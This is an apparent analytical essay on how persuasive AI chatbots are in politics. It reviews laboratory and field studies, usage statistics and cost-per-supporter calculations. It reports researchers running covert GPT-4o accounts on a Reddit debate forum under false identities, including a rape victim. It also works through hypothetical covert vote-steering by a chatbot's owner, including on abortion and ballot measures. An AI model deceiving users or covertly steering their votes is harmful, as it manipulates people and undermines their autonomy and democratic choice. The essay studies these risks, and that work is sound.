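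In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts the laboratory results but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, because getting someone's attention comes first and is harder.

The evidence from advertisements is weaker than it looks. Experiments on chatbots study conversations, so they don't imply that making a campaign video with AI will make it more persuasive. An election also has no control group. The Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, and a four-point polling error can have many causes unrelated to AI.

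Limited adoption could also explain why nobody saw an effect. If, hypothetically, a conversation changed the votes of 5 percent of the people who had one, 30,000 conversations would change 1,500 votes, too few for a poll to detect. That is the highest number of conversations the texting firm Vector Political had reported by July, across all its campaigns. The election results are therefore compatible with either a very persuasive chatbot or a useless one, although they suggest that the total effect was small.

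Measuring small effects requires large samples. A simple experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group to reliably detect a change of 1 percentage point in an evenly divided vote. Campaigns rarely run experiments that large, and influence operations have no reason to publish their results.

Tadepalli's evidence on foreign influence operations comes from OpenAI's first report on them, which found that none had spread widely. OpenAI has since given one Russian operation a much higher rating, although that operation used ChatGPT mostly for paperwork. Tadepalli adds that hardly anyone can remember an anonymous account changing their mind. But people tend to notice the clumsy accounts, and they may not remember where they first saw an argument that convinced them.

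At least one apparent success happened outside a laboratory. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts that posted comments written by GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to dispute it. The accounts changed minds more often than about 98% of the forum's users. In an OpenAI test, contractors who rated GPT-4o's arguments had placed it at about the 78th percentile. The accounts also used false identities, including that of a rape victim, so their success can't be credited to argument alone. Nobody paid the forum's users to take part, but they had come to have their views challenged, so the accounts didn't have to win their attention.

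Tadepalli answers the question of whether laboratory persuasion carries over to the world with a plain "no". That is probably about right for total effects so far, but it goes beyond the evidence as a claim about what would happen if many people did have these conversations.

### Conversations that people start themselves

A chatbot can influence people without being instructed to persuade them. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* (2025), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned some voters to discuss political issues with a chatbot in a setting meant to inform them. These voters became up to 5 percentage points more likely to express the same preference as the chatbot. The effects did not depend on voters' news consumption, interest in politics, or familiarity with language models.

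Aldahoul and colleagues also compared the answers of 31 models with those of American legislators, judges and voters. Many models looked moderate overall only because their strongly liberal answers on some topics offset strongly conservative answers on others. If users pick up this mix of views, their opinions on particular issues could shift without a poll of party support showing any change.

The researchers assigned people to these conversations, so their experiment does not show how often such conversations happen. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that in an ordinary week in September, about 5.75 percent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51 percent were about elections or voting, and around 0.01 percent asked Claude whom or what to vote for.

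Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10 percent of Americans' conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5 percent were about elections or voting, ten times the share in September. Most people wanted information, such as where a candidate stood, but they were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters know little about these contests, so new information should influence them most there, and someone who votes the same day has no time to forget it. Averages over eight weeks may therefore understate a chatbot's influence on such votes.

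Even a shift as small as the covert one could decide a close vote. If 30 percent of voters use one chatbot and its owner covertly changes the votes of 1 percent of them, the favored side gains 0.3 percentage points, enough to turn 49.8 percent into 50.1. But the estimate of 1 percentage point is very uncertain, and it comes from an issue on which the researchers expected opinions to be easy to change.

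### The cost of one more supporter

A campaign has to pay for attention, so it needs to know what each change of mind costs. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compare methods with a simple division:

cost per extra supporter = cost of reaching one person / chance that reaching them adds a supporter

The researchers began with an experiment in which 5,198 people either talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about lower college tuition for illegal immigrants, watched a teacher's video on the subject, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher's video each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points after a month or so. The researchers used the lasting 5-point effect in their calculation.

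To find out what it costs to start a conversation, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 each, including about 5 cents to run the model. They also tried offering people $1 to talk, and calculated the price of a conversation on Prolific, a paid survey website. As the comparison for ordinary campaigning, they used YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip, at $50 per 1,000 views.

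| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per extra supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 percentage points | $100 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 percentage points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 percentage points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 percentage points | $48 |

The version published in 2026 gives almost the same range for chatbots, $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

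The chatbot's advantage comes entirely from Chen and colleagues' assumption that an advertisement keeps 1 percent of its survey effect in the real world, where viewers may look away, while a chatbot conversation keeps 100 percent. They had asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners to estimate the figure for advertisements. The median answer was 14 percent, but the researchers used the lowest, 1 percent, because experts tend to overestimate persuasion. With the median answer, an advertisement costs about $7 per extra supporter ($0.05 / 0.007), far less than any of the chatbots. Chatbots cost less only if advertisements keep less than about 2 percent of their effect.

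The assumption of 100 percent is also generous, because Chen and colleagues found that people who arrived through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than paid survey participants did. Newer models persuade better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but doubling the effect would only lower the chatbot's cost to between $24 and $37.

It is also hard to get enough people to talk to the chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer of $1, only 73, or fewer than one in 100, wrote it at least two messages. At that rate, showing the offer to 130 million American adults would produce about 57,000 supporters. Prolific's roughly 110,000 active American users would produce 5,500. A month of YouTube advertisements could reach 42 million people, producing 21,000 supporters if 1 percent of them talked to the chatbot, or 294,000 at the experts' median estimate of that share.

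The calculation is different for a company that already owns a popular chatbot, because it doesn't have to buy attention. If covert mentions win over 1 percent of users, the company risks annoying 99 people for each supporter it gains. The harm to the company would depend on how many of them stopped using the chatbot, which the eight-week experiment could not measure.

### Guns, policing and abortion

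Abortion accounted for only 0.04 percent of conversations on the service that Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built, compared with 0.3 percent for immigration, 1.8 percent for economic problems and 4.5 percent for everyday questions about money and work. Participants held about 202,500 conversations during the eight weeks, so about 80 concerned abortion, or one for every 39 people. The researchers expected gun policy, like abortion, to offer fewer opportunities for persuasion than a basic income, but they give no figure for it. They did not test policing.

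A covert campaign on abortion would have far fewer openings, because economic problems came up 45 times as often. If mentions fell in the same proportion, the average would drop from just over two per person to about one for every 20 people. A chatbot could try to raise the issue in conversations about health, family or religion, but an argument about abortion would seem more out of place there than a remark about a basic income does in a conversation about layoffs. Most people also have firmer views on abortion and guns, so each mention would probably have less effect.

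Ballot measures may be an exception. A voter who has held the same opinion on abortion for thirty years may not know what a particular measure would change, and the same goes for local proposals on police oversight or gun permits. If the voter asks a chatbot to explain the measure, no one has to get the text in front of them, and the answer could affect their vote without changing any deeper opinion. None of these experiments tested this possibility.
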